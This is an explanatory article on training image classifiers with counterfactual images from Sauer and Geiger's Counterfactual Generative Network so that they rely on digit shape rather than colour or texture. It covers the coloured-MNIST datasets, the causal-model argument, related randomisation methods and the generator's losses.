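# Training image classifiers on counterfactual images so that they rely on shape and ignore colour and texture

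## Digit datasets in which colour and texture give away the label

Training on counterfactual images is a method for making an image classifier rely on an object's shape and ignore its colour, texture and background. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) built a generator that combines these properties from different classes, producing pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They then trained a classifier to name the class that supplied the shape. Their first experiments used handwritten digits, with colours or textures added so that the label was easy to guess from those alone. The digits are a toy problem, but they make it easy to check which property a classifier uses, which is hard to do with photographs.

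An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. The classifier here is a neural network that learns from labelled pictures. Training adjusts its weights in small steps so that it gives fewer wrong answers. Testing then counts its right answers on pictures not used in training.

Test pictures usually come from the same distribution as the training pictures, so each combination of properties turns up about as often in both sets. Researchers arrange this on purpose. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes. Accidental regularities in the training set then also hold in the test set, so relying on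 them doesn't lower a classifier's test accuracy, but it does cause errors when people use the classifier on pictures from a different distribution.

### Spurious cues

In the standard example, most photographs of cows show green pasture, so a network can classify most of its training pictures correctly by labelling any image with grass as "cow". It then fails on a cow on a beach. Grass is a spurious cue here, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not where the classifier is later used. Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning.

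The cow is mostly a thought experiment, but *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) measured the same effect on photographs of pets. A network trained only on bright dogs and dark cats got 92.5% right on a large test set with animals of every colour, but 75.0% on a set of dark dogs and bright cats. This gap appeared even though the network had already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

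If every dog in the training set is bright, brightness and dog shape fit the data equally well, so training error doesn't determine which one the network learns. Kim and colleagues think networks tend to learn colour because it is a simple feature to extract.

*Learning from Failure* (2020) trained networks on coloured digits in which colour and digit were correlated, then tested them on an unbiased set. A network trained to name the digit got 50.3% right, against 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour instead, so that the digit was the potential shortcut, the biased training data did almost no harm (99.97% against 100%). The correlation was the same in both cases, so correlation alone does not produce a shortcut, and the spurious cue also has to be easier to learn than the right one.

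### Construction of the three datasets

All three datasets start from MNIST, whose digits are white on black. *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Counterfactual Generative Networks”* (Bagad, Hilders and colleagues, 2022), one of two independent replications, lists 50,000 training and 10,000 test images for each dataset.

Kim and colleagues made Colored MNIST by assigning a distinct mean colour to each of the ten digit classes. For every training image, they drew a colour from a normal distribution around the class mean and painted the digit with it, leaving the background black. Zeros are reddish and ones are teal, for example, but the exact shade varies within each class. The wider the distribution, the less reliably colour predicts the digit. Kim and colleagues made seven versions, with spreads from 0.02 to 0.05. Sauer and Geiger used only the 0.02 version, in which colour predicts the digit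 best and a classifier is therefore most likely to ignore shape.

The papers define the 0.02 differently. Kim and colleagues write it as a variance, σ², and Sauer and Geiger call it "variance σ". Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues, who followed the same recipe in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020), describe it as a standard deviation. If each colour channel runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14, or 36 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A standard deviation of 0.02 is only 5 steps, which the eye would barely notice. The test scores further down fit a variance of 0.02 much better.

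Sauer and Geiger made the other two datasets. Double-colored MNIST follows the same procedure and also encodes the label in the background colour, so each image has two colour cues and one shape cue.

Wildlife MNIST replaces colours with textures to bring the digits closer to photographs, where classifiers also rely heavily on texture. Sauer and Geiger took ten images from the "striped" category of a public texture collection, one for each digit class, and ten from the "veiny" category for the backgrounds. To fill the digit or background in each picture, they cut a patch of 32 by 32 pixels from the larger texture image. They added no noise, but the textures still vary because two patches from different parts of the same image can look quite different. A classifier that uses texture therefore has to learn more than one fixed pattern per class, though the background gives it far more pixels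 to learn from than the digit's thin strokes.

### The randomised test set

For each test digit, Kim and colleagues chose one of the ten mean colours at random, then drew the actual colour around that mean with the same spread as in training. Sauer and Geiger also randomised the background colours and textures in the test sets of their own two datasets. In all these test sets, only the shape matches the label, and guessing scores 10%.

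Ten shapes and ten colours make a hundred possible pairs, but the training set of colored MNIST contains only ten of them. Adding a separate background cue with ten values raises the number of possible combinations to a thousand, and the training set still contains only ten.

A rule that uses only pixel colour does very well on the training set. The background of colored MNIST is black, so the brightest pixel belongs to the digit and gives the digit's colour (Ragonesi and colleagues extract the colour this way). The rule predicts whichever of the ten classes has the nearest colour. Kim and colleagues give the mean RGB colour of the 1s as (0, 128, 128) and that of the 3s as (0, 149, 182). A training 1 with the colour (5, 120, 140) would be about 15 units from the colour of the 1s and about 51 from that of the 3s, so the rule would correctly predict 1. It would also predict 1 for a 7 of the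 same colour in the randomised test set. On that test set, the rule is right only when a digit receives its own class colour by chance, which happens one time in ten.

More data of the same kind would not help. *REPAIR* (2019) makes this point about another set of coloured digits, where the fault lies in the procedure for collecting the images, so a larger collection from the same procedure has it too. Artificial images from an ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN) would not help either. A GAN consists of two neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's output resemble the training set more and more closely. On colored MNIST, that resemblance includes the link between digit and colour. Sauer and Geiger point out that a GAN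 approximates the training distribution, so if all the zeros in that distribution are red, the GAN cannot produce a green one.

### Accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier

Sauer and Geiger trained a small convolutional network on the original training digits alone, in which shape, colour, texture and background all match the label. Bagad and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same numbers, although they ran most of their experiments only once.

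| Dataset | Training accuracy, original | Test accuracy, original | Training accuracy, replication | Test accuracy, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.9% | 99.7% | 37.6% |
| Double-colored MNIST | 100% | 10.3% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Wildlife MNIST | 100% | 10.1% | 100% | 10.8% |

On double-colored and Wildlife MNIST, the classifier has perfect training accuracy but does no better than guessing on the test set, so it has learned nothing useful about digits. Someone who looked only at the training score, or at a test set with the same colours, would not notice the problem. Shape can be learned from these images, since adding counterfactual images to the training data raises all three test scores above 85%.

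Kim and colleagues showed more directly that the network uses colour. They recoloured the whole test set of colored MNIST around a single class colour and counted the ordinary network's answers for each true digit. Whatever the true digit, the answers were concentrated in the same few classes. The 1s and the 3s, whose colours are both bluish green, shared some of these patterns.

The 35.9% in the table is odd, because a network that had learned colour alone should score 10% here too. The likely reason is that the colours overlap, though this is an inference from how the data were made. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) describes how, in a similar set of digits, the colours of different classes overlap as the spread grows and become less reliable signs of the digit. Where two classes share a colour, only shape can tell them apart, so training pushes the network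 to learn some shape.

Mean colours are on record for only one pair of digits, the 1s and the 3s, and they lie about 58 steps apart. With a standard deviation of 36 steps, a rule that picks the nearer of the two colours would mistake about one in five 1s for a 3, and about one in five 3s for a 1. Those errors alone would make up about 4% of the training set. The network gets only 0.5% of the training set wrong, so it must be using something besides colour. Memorising individual training digits could explain the low training error, but not the test score, which is well above chance.

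However, telling 1s from 3s when they are bluish green would raise the test score by only about two points. To reach 35.9%, the network has to use shape in many more cases, either because other colours also overlap or because shape features it learned for one pair of digits carry over to others.

Scores at other spreads point the same way. Ragonesi and colleagues trained an ordinary network on each of the seven versions of colored MNIST:

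| Spread | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 47.6% | 54.2% | 66.4% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 83.8% | 87.0% |

The network learns more about shape when colour is a less reliable guide to the label in training. This is also the reason to think that the spread of 0.05 is a variance. If it were a standard deviation, the colours of the 1s and the 3s would still be confused only about one time in a hundred, and it would be hard to explain why the network learns shape at all.

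The same explanation applies to double-colored MNIST. When a digit's colour leaves the label ambiguous, the background colour nearly always resolves the ambiguity, so shape adds little information. In Wildlife MNIST, a patch of texture from the digit and another from the background presumably identify the label in the same way.

The figure of 35.9% is only a rough guide, because the baseline on colored MNIST seems to lie between a third and a half depending on the set-up. Ragonesi and colleagues got 47.6% at the same nominal spread with a network of their own design. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) also gives 47.6%, but its baseline accuracies match those of Ragonesi and colleagues at all seven spreads, so it is probably not a separate measurement. The two harder datasets leave less room for such differences, so they better test whether a method has taught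 a classifier anything about shape.

### Two-colour MNIST is a different dataset

Arjovsky and colleagues published a different dataset that is also called "Colored MNIST", so the two are easy to confuse. Theirs has two classes and two colours. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They paired each label with a colour, red or green, and coloured the digits so that the colour disagrees with the final label for 20% of the digits in one part of the training data, 10% in the other part, and 90% in the test set.

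Because a quarter of the labels contradict the shape, a classifier that recognises every shape perfectly can score only 75%, while one that uses only colour scores about 85% in training. A network that switched from colour to shape would therefore make more training errors. On the colored MNIST of Kim and colleagues, shape always matches the label, so a network could use it without making more training errors.

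The test sets also differ. Kim and colleagues made colour uninformative, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues reversed its relation to the label, so a network that relies on colour does worse than chance. Their ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in test, where guessing would give 50%. A network given only grey versions of the images reached 73.0%, close to the ceiling of 75%. On the randomised digits of Kim and colleagues, a score of 73.0% would mean that the classifier made avoidable errors on more than a quarter of the digits. Scores from the two datasets therefore cannot be compared, even for the same method.

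The mix-up has appeared in print. Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, the second replication of Sauer and Geiger's work, describe colored MNIST as "digits in red or green", which fits the two-colour set. The error seems to be only in the description, because they worked from Sauer and Geiger's code and their best classifiers score above 90% on the test digits. A classifier that relies on shape could not score that high if a quarter of the labels were wrong.

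## Why mixing the cues at random leaves only shape to learn

In the three datasets of digits, the class label determines both the digit's shape and its colour or texture. Sauer and Geiger break this link by generating new images, choosing the shape, the digit's filling and the background separately at random. They describe the procedure as a causal model.

### A causal model of a coloured digit

A structural causal model is a list of assignments, one for each variable. Each assignment computes a variable from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything else that affects it. The noise terms are independent of one another. Assignments are written with := and work in one direction only, so a change on the right changes the variable on the left, but not the reverse.

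Sauer and Geiger's model for digits has four assignments:

- M := f_shape(Y1, U1)
- F := f_text1(Y2, U2)
- B := f_text2(Y3, U3)
- X := C(M, F, B)

M is a mask that gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs to the digit. F is the colour or texture that fills the digit, and B is that of the background. A separate neural network, called a mechanism, produces each of the three from a class label Y and noise U. The noise accounts for variation within a class, such as different handwriting or a slightly different shade. C is a fixed rule that pastes F over B where the mask is close to 1, and X is the finished image. Sauer and Geiger call the whole generator a Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN).

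An intervention replaces one or more assignments and leaves the others unchanged. The simplest kind sets a variable to a fixed value, written do(F = teal). Setting a value differs from observing it. In colored MNIST, a teal digit is probably a 1, because the 1s are teal. But if someone picks a digit at random and paints it teal, the colour gives no information about which digit it is.

A counterfactual describes how one particular case would have turned out if something had been different, such as how this handwritten 1 would have looked in red with exactly the same strokes. To construct it, we keep the noise terms of that case and change only the assignment that sets the colour.

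### Independent labels

In the original training images, Y1 = Y2 = Y3. To make a counterfactual image, Sauer and Geiger draw each of the three labels independently, with equal probability for every class. The classifier has to predict Y1, the shape label.

The colour F depends only on Y2 and U2, which are both independent of Y1, so the probability that the shape label is 4 is one in ten whatever the colour. The same holds for the background, and for colour and background together. The rule that picks the class with the nearest colour is therefore right on only 10% of counterfactual images. Y1 can affect the image only through the mask M, so P(Y1 | M, F, B) = P(Y1 | M). Once the mask is known, colour and background give no further information about the shape label.

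One counterfactual image in ten has the colour of its own class by chance, and these images have to stay in the training set. If Sauer and Geiger always chose a wrong colour, a digit in teal, the colour of class 1, could never be a 1, and colour would again help to predict the label.

The classifier receives the finished picture and has to infer the mask from it, which is impossible if the digit and the background happen to have the same colour.

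The argument rules out colour alone as a cue, but not features that combine colour with shape, such as mean brightness. On a black background, mean brightness depends on how bright the colour is and how much ink the digit has. An 8 usually has more ink than a 1, so a network could use brightness to help predict the digit even when the colours are random. Puli (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, adds a requirement that excludes such features. The label and the spurious cue must be independent in the data, and also independent given the features that the network extracts. Brightness doesn't meet this requirement, because brightness and colour together reveal the amount of ink, which helps predict the digit. Puli proves that the most informative features that meet the requirement give the best performance however the cue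 and the label are related later. Relying on brightness would do little harm on the randomised test set, where the colours are as random as in the counterfactual images, but it would do harm if, say, all the 1s in a later dataset were unusually bright.

### One image or several from the same noise

Sauer and Geiger distinguish interventional images from counterfactual ones, though both use independent labels. They draw new noise for each interventional image. For counterfactual images, they keep the noise and redraw the labels, so one noise sample yields several images, such as the same slanted 7 in red, green and blue. On colored MNIST, they make at most ten counterfactual images per noise sample, because each shape can have only ten colours.

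Any single image is equally likely under both procedures, so the independence argument gives no reason to prefer either. Sauer and Geiger still found that counterfactual images gave better classifiers. They suggest that several versions of one image provide a more stable signal. When the number of images is limited, a set in which only the colour changes presumably makes it easier to learn that colour is irrelevant.

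The paper describes the noise in two ways. In one passage, the authors draw it once and feed it to all the mechanisms. In another, they draw it separately for each mechanism, which fits the model's independent U1, U2 and U3. With shared noise, colour alone would still give no information about Y1, but the exact shade could be linked to the handwriting, which might help a classifier interpret an unclear shape.

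The usual definition of a counterfactual comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has three steps. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) describes them for images. Abduction recovers the factors behind a given image, action changes one of them, and prediction generates the new image. Sauer and Geiger skip abduction. They never infer the noise behind a real photograph or digit, and only vary images that the CGN has made from random numbers.

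Training a classifier does not require abduction, because the argument depends only on a large set of images with independent factors. Abduction would be needed to find out how a classifier would have labelled a particular photograph if its background had been different.

### The effect of keeping real images in the training set

Sauer and Geiger train their classifier on both real and counterfactual images, and colour still predicts the label in the real ones. How much this matters depends on the ratio of real to counterfactual images. A small made-up example illustrates this, with percentages calculated rather than taken from any of the papers.

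A digit might have the colour of the 4s and a shape that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9. If colour matches class perfectly in the real images and is chosen uniformly at random from ten colours in the counterfactual ones, every real digit with this shape and colour is a 4. Among counterfactual digits with this shape, 4s and 9s are equally common, and a tenth of each have this colour. With r counterfactual images for every real one, the odds of 4 against 9 are therefore (1 + r/10) to r/10, or (1 + 10/r) to 1.

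| Training images | Probability that the digit is a 4 |
|---|---|
| Real only | 100% |
| 50,000 real and 10,000 counterfactual | 98% |
| 50,000 real and 50,000 counterfactual | 92% |
| 50,000 real and 1,000,000 counterfactual | 60% |
| Counterfactual only | 50% |

The best possible predictor for each training set would give these outputs, so removing the reliance on colour requires changing the data rather than improving the training.

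The factor 1 + 10/r multiplies the odds given by the shape. If the shape favours 9 by four to one, a predictor trained on equal numbers of real and counterfactual images still answers 4, with a probability of 73%. With twenty counterfactual images per real one, that probability falls to 27% and the predictor answers 9. If the shape favours 9 by a thousand to one, colour makes no practical difference in either case. Including real images therefore leaves the predictor somewhat reliant on colour, mainly where the shape is unclear.

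A classifier can score well on the randomised test set and still use colour for difficult digits. A 9 gets the colour of the 4s only one time in ten, and most 9s don't look like 4s, so using colour this way rarely causes an error.

Sauer and Geiger could instead cancel the link between shape and colour exactly by adding nine generated images for every real one, with the wrong colours in equal proportions. Each of the hundred pairs of shape and colour would then be equally common. Using only wrong colours is a mistake when the classifier trains on generated images alone, but here it offsets the real images, in which the colour is always right.

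All of these sums assume that the classifier cannot tell real images from generated ones. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves that if the two kinds differ, no set of added images can make the label independent of the cue and the image's origin taken together. This is because adding generated images doesn't change the real ones, and among those the cue still predicts the label. A classifier that recognised generated digits by small flaws could ignore colour on those and keep using it on the real ones. The test digits are real handwriting, so it would use colour on them too.

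The theorem is about the data, and a network may or may not exploit the difference between real and generated images. On the digits it mostly doesn't, since a classifier that relied on colour whenever an image looked real would score about 10% on the randomised test set, and Sauer and Geiger's classifiers score above 85%. Qraitem and colleagues avoid the problem by training first on balanced generated images and then on real ones. They report gains of up to 20% over earlier methods in accuracy on the group of photographs classified least accurately. They warn that the network may relearn the spurious cue in the second stage, so they combine their procedure with other corrections.

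### Confounding and mutual information

Reddy and colleagues have a theory of which factors need randomising. In their model, hidden common causes, called confounders, affect a set of factors Z0 to Zn, and an invertible function g turns the factors into an image. Only Z0, the causal factor, determines the label. For digits, Z0 is the shape, and the other factors are properties such as digit colour and background colour.

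Two factors are unconfounded if observing the value of one has the same effect on the probabilities of the other as setting that value. For shape and colour, this means p(shape | colour) equals p(shape | do(colour)). Reddy and colleagues measure confounding by taking the average logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, doing the same with shape and colour swapped, and adding the two results.

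Their graph contains no arrows between factors, so changing a digit's colour does not change its shape, and p(shape | do(colour)) equals p(shape). The average logarithm of p(shape | colour) / p(shape) is the mutual information of shape and colour, which is how much one reveals about the other. Swapping shape and colour gives the same value, so confounding, the sum of the two, is twice the mutual information. With ten equally common classes and a perfect match between shape and colour, the mutual information is log2(10), or 3.32 bits, and the confounding is 6.64 bits. If shape and colour are independent, both are zero.

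Intervening on the shape cuts the arrows from the confounders to the shape, which is enough to make the shape independent of everything else. Reddy and colleagues conclude that randomising every factor, as the CGN does, is "neither necessary nor efficient". On double-colored MNIST, one could draw a random shape and keep the digit and background colours in their original pairs, which gives a hundred combinations to cover instead of the CGN's thousand.

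The drawback of this saving is that the randomised test set contains digit colours on backgrounds they never had in training, and independence in the training data gives no guarantee for combinations missing from it. The CGN's images include these combinations. Sauer and Geiger can also use the same images to train classifiers for texture or background, which would not work if those two still varied together.

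The result also applies only to the generated images, although Reddy and colleagues present adding them to the original data as a way to bring the mutual information to zero. Under the assumptions of the example above, equal numbers of real and counterfactual images leave 0.90 of the 3.32 bits. Twenty counterfactual images per real one leave 0.013 bits, which is very little on average but still enough to raise the probability of one label for the 4-or-9 digit from 50% to 60%.

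The assumption that factors share causes but do not cause each other is reasonable for coloured digits, where the class label determines both shape and colour. It is less safe for photographs. Camels live in deserts, so the animal is partly a cause of the background. In that case, intervening on the animal gives the same distribution of backgrounds as observing it. One of the two terms in the measure then vanishes, confounding equals the mutual information instead of twice that, and an intervention on the animal alone leaves the link in place. Randomising the background removes the link under either assumption, which is a reason to prefer the CGN's more thorough approach. Swapping the animal and keeping the old background would also work, but only because holding the background fixed is a second intervention.

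Reddy and colleagues also assume that every image comes from exactly one set of factors and that shape fully determines the label. A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 cannot satisfy both assumptions. If "shape" means the drawn outline, it doesn't determine the label, and if it means the class, the same image can come from two classes. The theory therefore leaves out unclear digits, on which a classifier trained on a mixed set is most likely to rely on colour.

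It also assumes a generator that can change the shape and nothing else. Reddy and colleagues train theirs on the part of their data in which the factors vary independently, but Sauer and Geiger's digit dataset has no such part.

### Randomisation in robotics and data augmentation

Robotics researchers had already used random textures for a similar purpose. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on simulated pictures to locate objects on a table. For each picture, they gave every surface a random plain colour, gradient or checker pattern, and varied the lights and the camera. The network therefore could not use colour to find the target object and had to rely on size and shape. On 480 webcam pictures of real objects, its average error was about 1.5 cm.

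Accuracy dropped sharply when Tobin and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 textures. The digits have only ten, and the randomised test set reuses them, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a classifier would ignore a colour it had never encountered. When Tobin and colleagues trained without other objects on the table, the error on real tables with other objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, so random textures gave no protection against a factor kept constant in training.

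*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the same independence argument in general form. An image depends on two independent properties, a relevant one x and an irrelevant one e, and the researcher can generate an image for any pair of values. If the label does not depend on e, training favours predictions that ignore e.

Mixing the cues at random is easy in a simulator, because it stores an object's shape and texture separately. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually begin by building a simulator that is close to the real environment. Sauer and Geiger have no simulator for digits or animals, so the CGN has to learn to act as one from images in which the factors never vary separately. The independence argument doesn't explain how that is possible.

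The random combinations don't have to look realistic. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* that it is enough to vary the properties that also vary in the real world, as long as the changes don't alter the task. For example, if a robot has to reach a red target, the target should stay red. By this standard, a cat with elephant skin is a suitable training image for a classifier of shapes.

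Editing existing pictures can sometimes replace a generator. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) treats such edits, known as data augmentation, as simulated interventions. In the paper's example, the country where a photograph was taken is a confounder because it affects both the animal and the landscape. A real intervention would mean moving a cow to a desert. An edit can simulate this if changing the finished picture has the same result as changing the cause before taking the picture.

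Ilse and colleagues used an automatic procedure to choose two edits for the two-colour MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues: random changes of hue and small shifts of position. These edits raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 74.1%, just below the ceiling of 75%. Applying all the edits on their list at once gave only 65.4%, probably because some combinations also damage the shape.

Hue changes would be less effective on the digits of Kim and colleagues, because the colours of the 1s and the 3s also differ in brightness, which a change of hue preserves. On Wildlife MNIST, a new hue would preserve the stripe pattern, which identifies the class. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may miss part of the spurious cue or damage the right one. In a simulation with five spurious features, adding noise to all five worked as well as training on the right features alone. When noise was also added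 to some of the right features, this augmentation still worked better than ordinary training as long as it covered at least three of the five spurious ones.

More recently, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) reached the same conditions in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*. They show that augmentation works as an intervention when the edits leave the true outcome unchanged, and that it reduces confounding bias when the edits act on spurious features.

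### Traces of one mechanism in another's output

The independence argument requires each mechanism of the CGN to control only its own property. If this failed completely, so that the texture mechanism drew the whole digit and the mask was 1 everywhere, the picture would show the digit of class Y2 in the colour of Y2. The shape label Y1 would be a random number unrelated to the picture, so a classifier could learn nothing from such images.

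Smaller failures are harder to notice. The mask is the only path from Y1 to the image, so anything in the mask that varies with Y1 becomes a cue, even if it has nothing to do with shape. If the strokes had a mask value of 0.9 for 4s and 1.0 for 9s, a little background would show through the 4s, and a classifier could learn to separate the two digits by their transparency. Real digits have no such difference, so the generator would have introduced a new spurious cue that random colours would not remove.

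Traces of the other two labels are less of a problem for a shape classifier. In their experiments on photographs, Sauer and Geiger found backgrounds that still contained remains of the original object, such as a dog's snout. They consider this harmless because the new object covers the remains. Even a visible snout would only be a distraction, since it comes from the background class Y3, which is independent of the shape label. A background classifier, however, could use the snout as a clue and learn to recognise dogs instead of their surroundings. Similarly, the texture that the CGN produces for a small object, such as a bird high in the sky, can consist largely of background, so a texture classifier could learn sky instead of feathers.

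## The generator that separates shape, texture and background

The CGN needs separate controls for shape, digit colour and background, but it has to learn them from images in which the three never vary separately. Sauer and Geiger therefore design each part of the generator so that it can produce little besides its own property. This limits the ways training can divide the properties among the parts.

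### Ordinary generators on colored MNIST

A GAN trained on colored MNIST copies the link between colour and shape. Sauer and Geiger found the same problem with a variational autoencoder (VAE), another common type of generator. A VAE's encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. Feeding new numbers to the decoder produces new images. Sauer and Geiger chose the β-VAE, a version whose training also pushes the latent variables to be statistically independent, in the hope that each will control one recognisable property, such as colour.

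With two latent variables, the digits formed tidy clusters, but changing either variable altered colour and shape together. Adding more variables did not separate colour from shape. A blog post by the Autonomous Vision Group, both authors' research group, reports clusters of red zeros and yellow eights but no blue zeros.

Stronger pressure towards independence between the variables would probably make colour and shape even harder to separate. If one variable controlled colour and another controlled shape, the two would be almost perfectly correlated across the training images. The β-VAE's training objective penalises correlated variables, so it favours a single variable for the class that changes both properties at once.

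An ordinary GAN that receives the class label as an input uses that one label for both colour and shape. Giving each property its own label input would not separate them by itself, because the two labels would agree on every training image and the data would not show which input should control which property. The network's design therefore has to determine this.

### One digit, pixel by pixel

Each texture mechanism in the digit version of the CGN outputs a full picture, f for the digit's filling and b for the background. The fixed composition rule, alpha blending, has no weights to learn. It combines the two pictures with the mask m at each pixel to give the finished image x:

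x = m · f + (1 − m) · b

The table tracks three pixels of a handwritten 1 in the style of double-colored MNIST. The filling colours are the class means of the 1s and the 3s from Kim and colleagues, and the background colours are made up.

| Pixel | Mask | All three labels are 1 | Shape label 1, filling label 3, background label 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the stroke | 1.0 | (0, 128, 128) | (0, 149, 182) |
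| Edge of the stroke | 0.5 | (60, 74, 74) | (100, 165, 111) |
| Outside the digit | 0.0 | (120, 20, 20) | (200, 181, 40) |

The edge pixel in the third column is half teal filling and half dark red background, so its green value is 0.5 · 128 + 0.5 · 20 = 74. The last column is a counterfactual image with the same shape label and shape noise as before, so the mask is the same and the strokes don't move.

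The Autonomous Vision Group explains that all three mechanisms receive the same label during training, so the generator only makes combinations that also occur among the real images. After training, giving the mechanisms different labels is enough to mix the colours.

The blending rule helps separate the properties. The mask holds a single number per pixel, which applies equally to red, green and blue, so the shape mechanism cannot make a digit teal by itself, and the colour has to come from the texture mechanisms.

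The composition rule also closely resembles how Kim and colleagues and Sauer and Geiger made the datasets, since they filled in the digit and the background separately. The digits are therefore an unusually easy case for this generator. Sauer and Geiger call the rule a powerful bias that is crucial to the model, but they expect it to fail on scenes with several objects and on medical images, which often have no clear foreground.

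### Shuffled patches

With the blending rule alone, a texture mechanism could still draw the whole digit while the mask is 1 everywhere. To prevent this, Sauer and Geiger add a layer just before the final output of the texture mechanisms. The layer cuts its input into square patches and rearranges them at random. This breaks up large shapes but leaves a plain colour looking the same and a fine pattern of stripes recognisable.

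Shuffling also lets training correct parts of the texture that the mask would otherwise hide. A small change in f changes the finished pixel m times as much, and a small change in b changes it (1 − m) times as much. Where the mask is 0, the filling doesn't affect the image, so training can't correct the filling there. Without shuffling, the texture for class 1 would be trained mostly down the middle of the image, where the strokes of the 1s are. If the CGN then filled a 0 with this texture, the left and right sides of the ring would show pixels that training had never corrected. With shuffling, any patch can land under a stroke, so every patch has to look right. The same applies to the background behind the digit.

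This probably helps to explain a result that surprised Sauer and Geiger. The generator learned to produce realistic textures on Wildlife MNIST, even though each stripe pattern was visible only within the thin strokes of a digit.

Patches nearly as large as the image would preserve much of a digit's shape, while one-pixel patches would destroy the stripes as well as the shape. Medium-sized patches may leave visible seams in a texture, although the final layer comes after the shuffling and can smooth them. Any remaining seams would be a small difference between generated and real images, of the kind that Qraitem and colleagues warn about.

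On the digits, the background mechanism is a second texture mechanism, because neither a plain colour nor a veiny pattern needs a coherent layout. Sauer and Geiger train this whole generator from scratch. In photographs, a landscape background needs a coherent layout, and the position of an eye matters in an animal's texture. The version for photographs therefore replaces the shuffling with other methods and relies on pretrained networks.

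### The adversarial loss

A loss is a number that measures how bad the network's output is, and training changes the weights to lower it. For digits, the main loss is adversarial, as in a GAN, so it falls when the discriminator classifies a generated image as a real training digit. In the usual form, the generator's loss is −ln D, where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the image is real. The loss drops from 2.30 at D = 0.1 to 0.11 at D = 0.9. Sauer and Geiger do not state the formula they used for digits.

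The discriminator presumably receives the class label too. If it checked only whether an image looks like a real digit, the generator could produce a realistic red zero when given the label 4, and generated images would not have to match their labels.

All three mechanisms learn from this one judgement of the finished image, because the training data contain no masks or separate textures. The training signal for the mask is proportional to f − b, the difference between filling and background at each pixel. Where the two have nearly the same colour, changing the mask hardly changes the image, so the shape mechanism gets almost no training signal.

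The labels also have to match during training because of the adversarial loss. The real images include no green zeros, so if the generator made some, the discriminator would quickly learn that they are fake, and the generator would learn to stop making them. No loss therefore measures the quality of the mixed images, which are good only if the mechanisms have become separate. Sauer and Geiger judged the images by eye, because the standard quality scores assume natural-looking pictures, and used the accuracy of the trained classifiers as numerical evidence.

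### The shape loss

Sauer and Geiger add a shape loss with two terms, one for how sharp the mask is and one for its size. The term for sharpness is the binary entropy of each mask value, summed over the pixels:

−m log2(m) − (1 − m) log2(1 − m)

The binary entropy of a mask value m is 1 at m = 0.5, 0.47 at m = 0.9, 0.08 at m = 0.99, and 0 at m = 0 and m = 1. Minimising it pushes every pixel to belong wholly to the digit or the background. This discourages half-transparent strokes, which could otherwise become a new cue to the class. But the term also penalises the soft grey edges of real MNIST digits, so the generator has to balance sharp masks against realistic ones.

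An empty mask and a completely full mask both have zero entropy, although neither contains a digit. The term for size is meant to exclude them. With μ for the average of the mask over all pixels and a threshold τ of 0.1, the paper prints it as:

max(0, τ − μ) + max(0, μ − τ)

At most one of the two parts is above zero at a time, so the sum is the distance |μ − 0.1|, which is lowest when the object covers exactly a tenth of the image. According to the text beside the formula, however, the average should lie between 0.1 and 0.9, which would require max(0, 0.1 − μ) + max(0, μ − 0.9). Bagad and colleagues reprint the first formula in their replication without comment.

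| Average of the mask | Loss from the printed formula | Loss with limits of 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 (empty) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.00 (full) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The printed formula is probably a mistake. The best evidence comes from the experiments on photographs, where Sauer and Geiger use the same threshold and report average mask values. With all losses switched on, the average was 0.3, and Bagad and colleagues measured the same value. Since this loss had a weight of 500, the printed formula would have added at least 500 × 0.2 = 100 to the total loss for such masks, and training should have pushed their average down towards 0.1.

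When Sauer and Geiger removed the texture loss, the mask average rose to 0.9, and when they removed the background loss, it fell to 0.1. These values match the two limits in the text. Bagad and colleagues got 0.4 instead of 0.9 when they removed the texture loss, but 0.4 is also within the limits and far from 0.1. These results don't prove which formula Sauer and Geiger used on the digits, for which they report neither mask averages nor loss weights.

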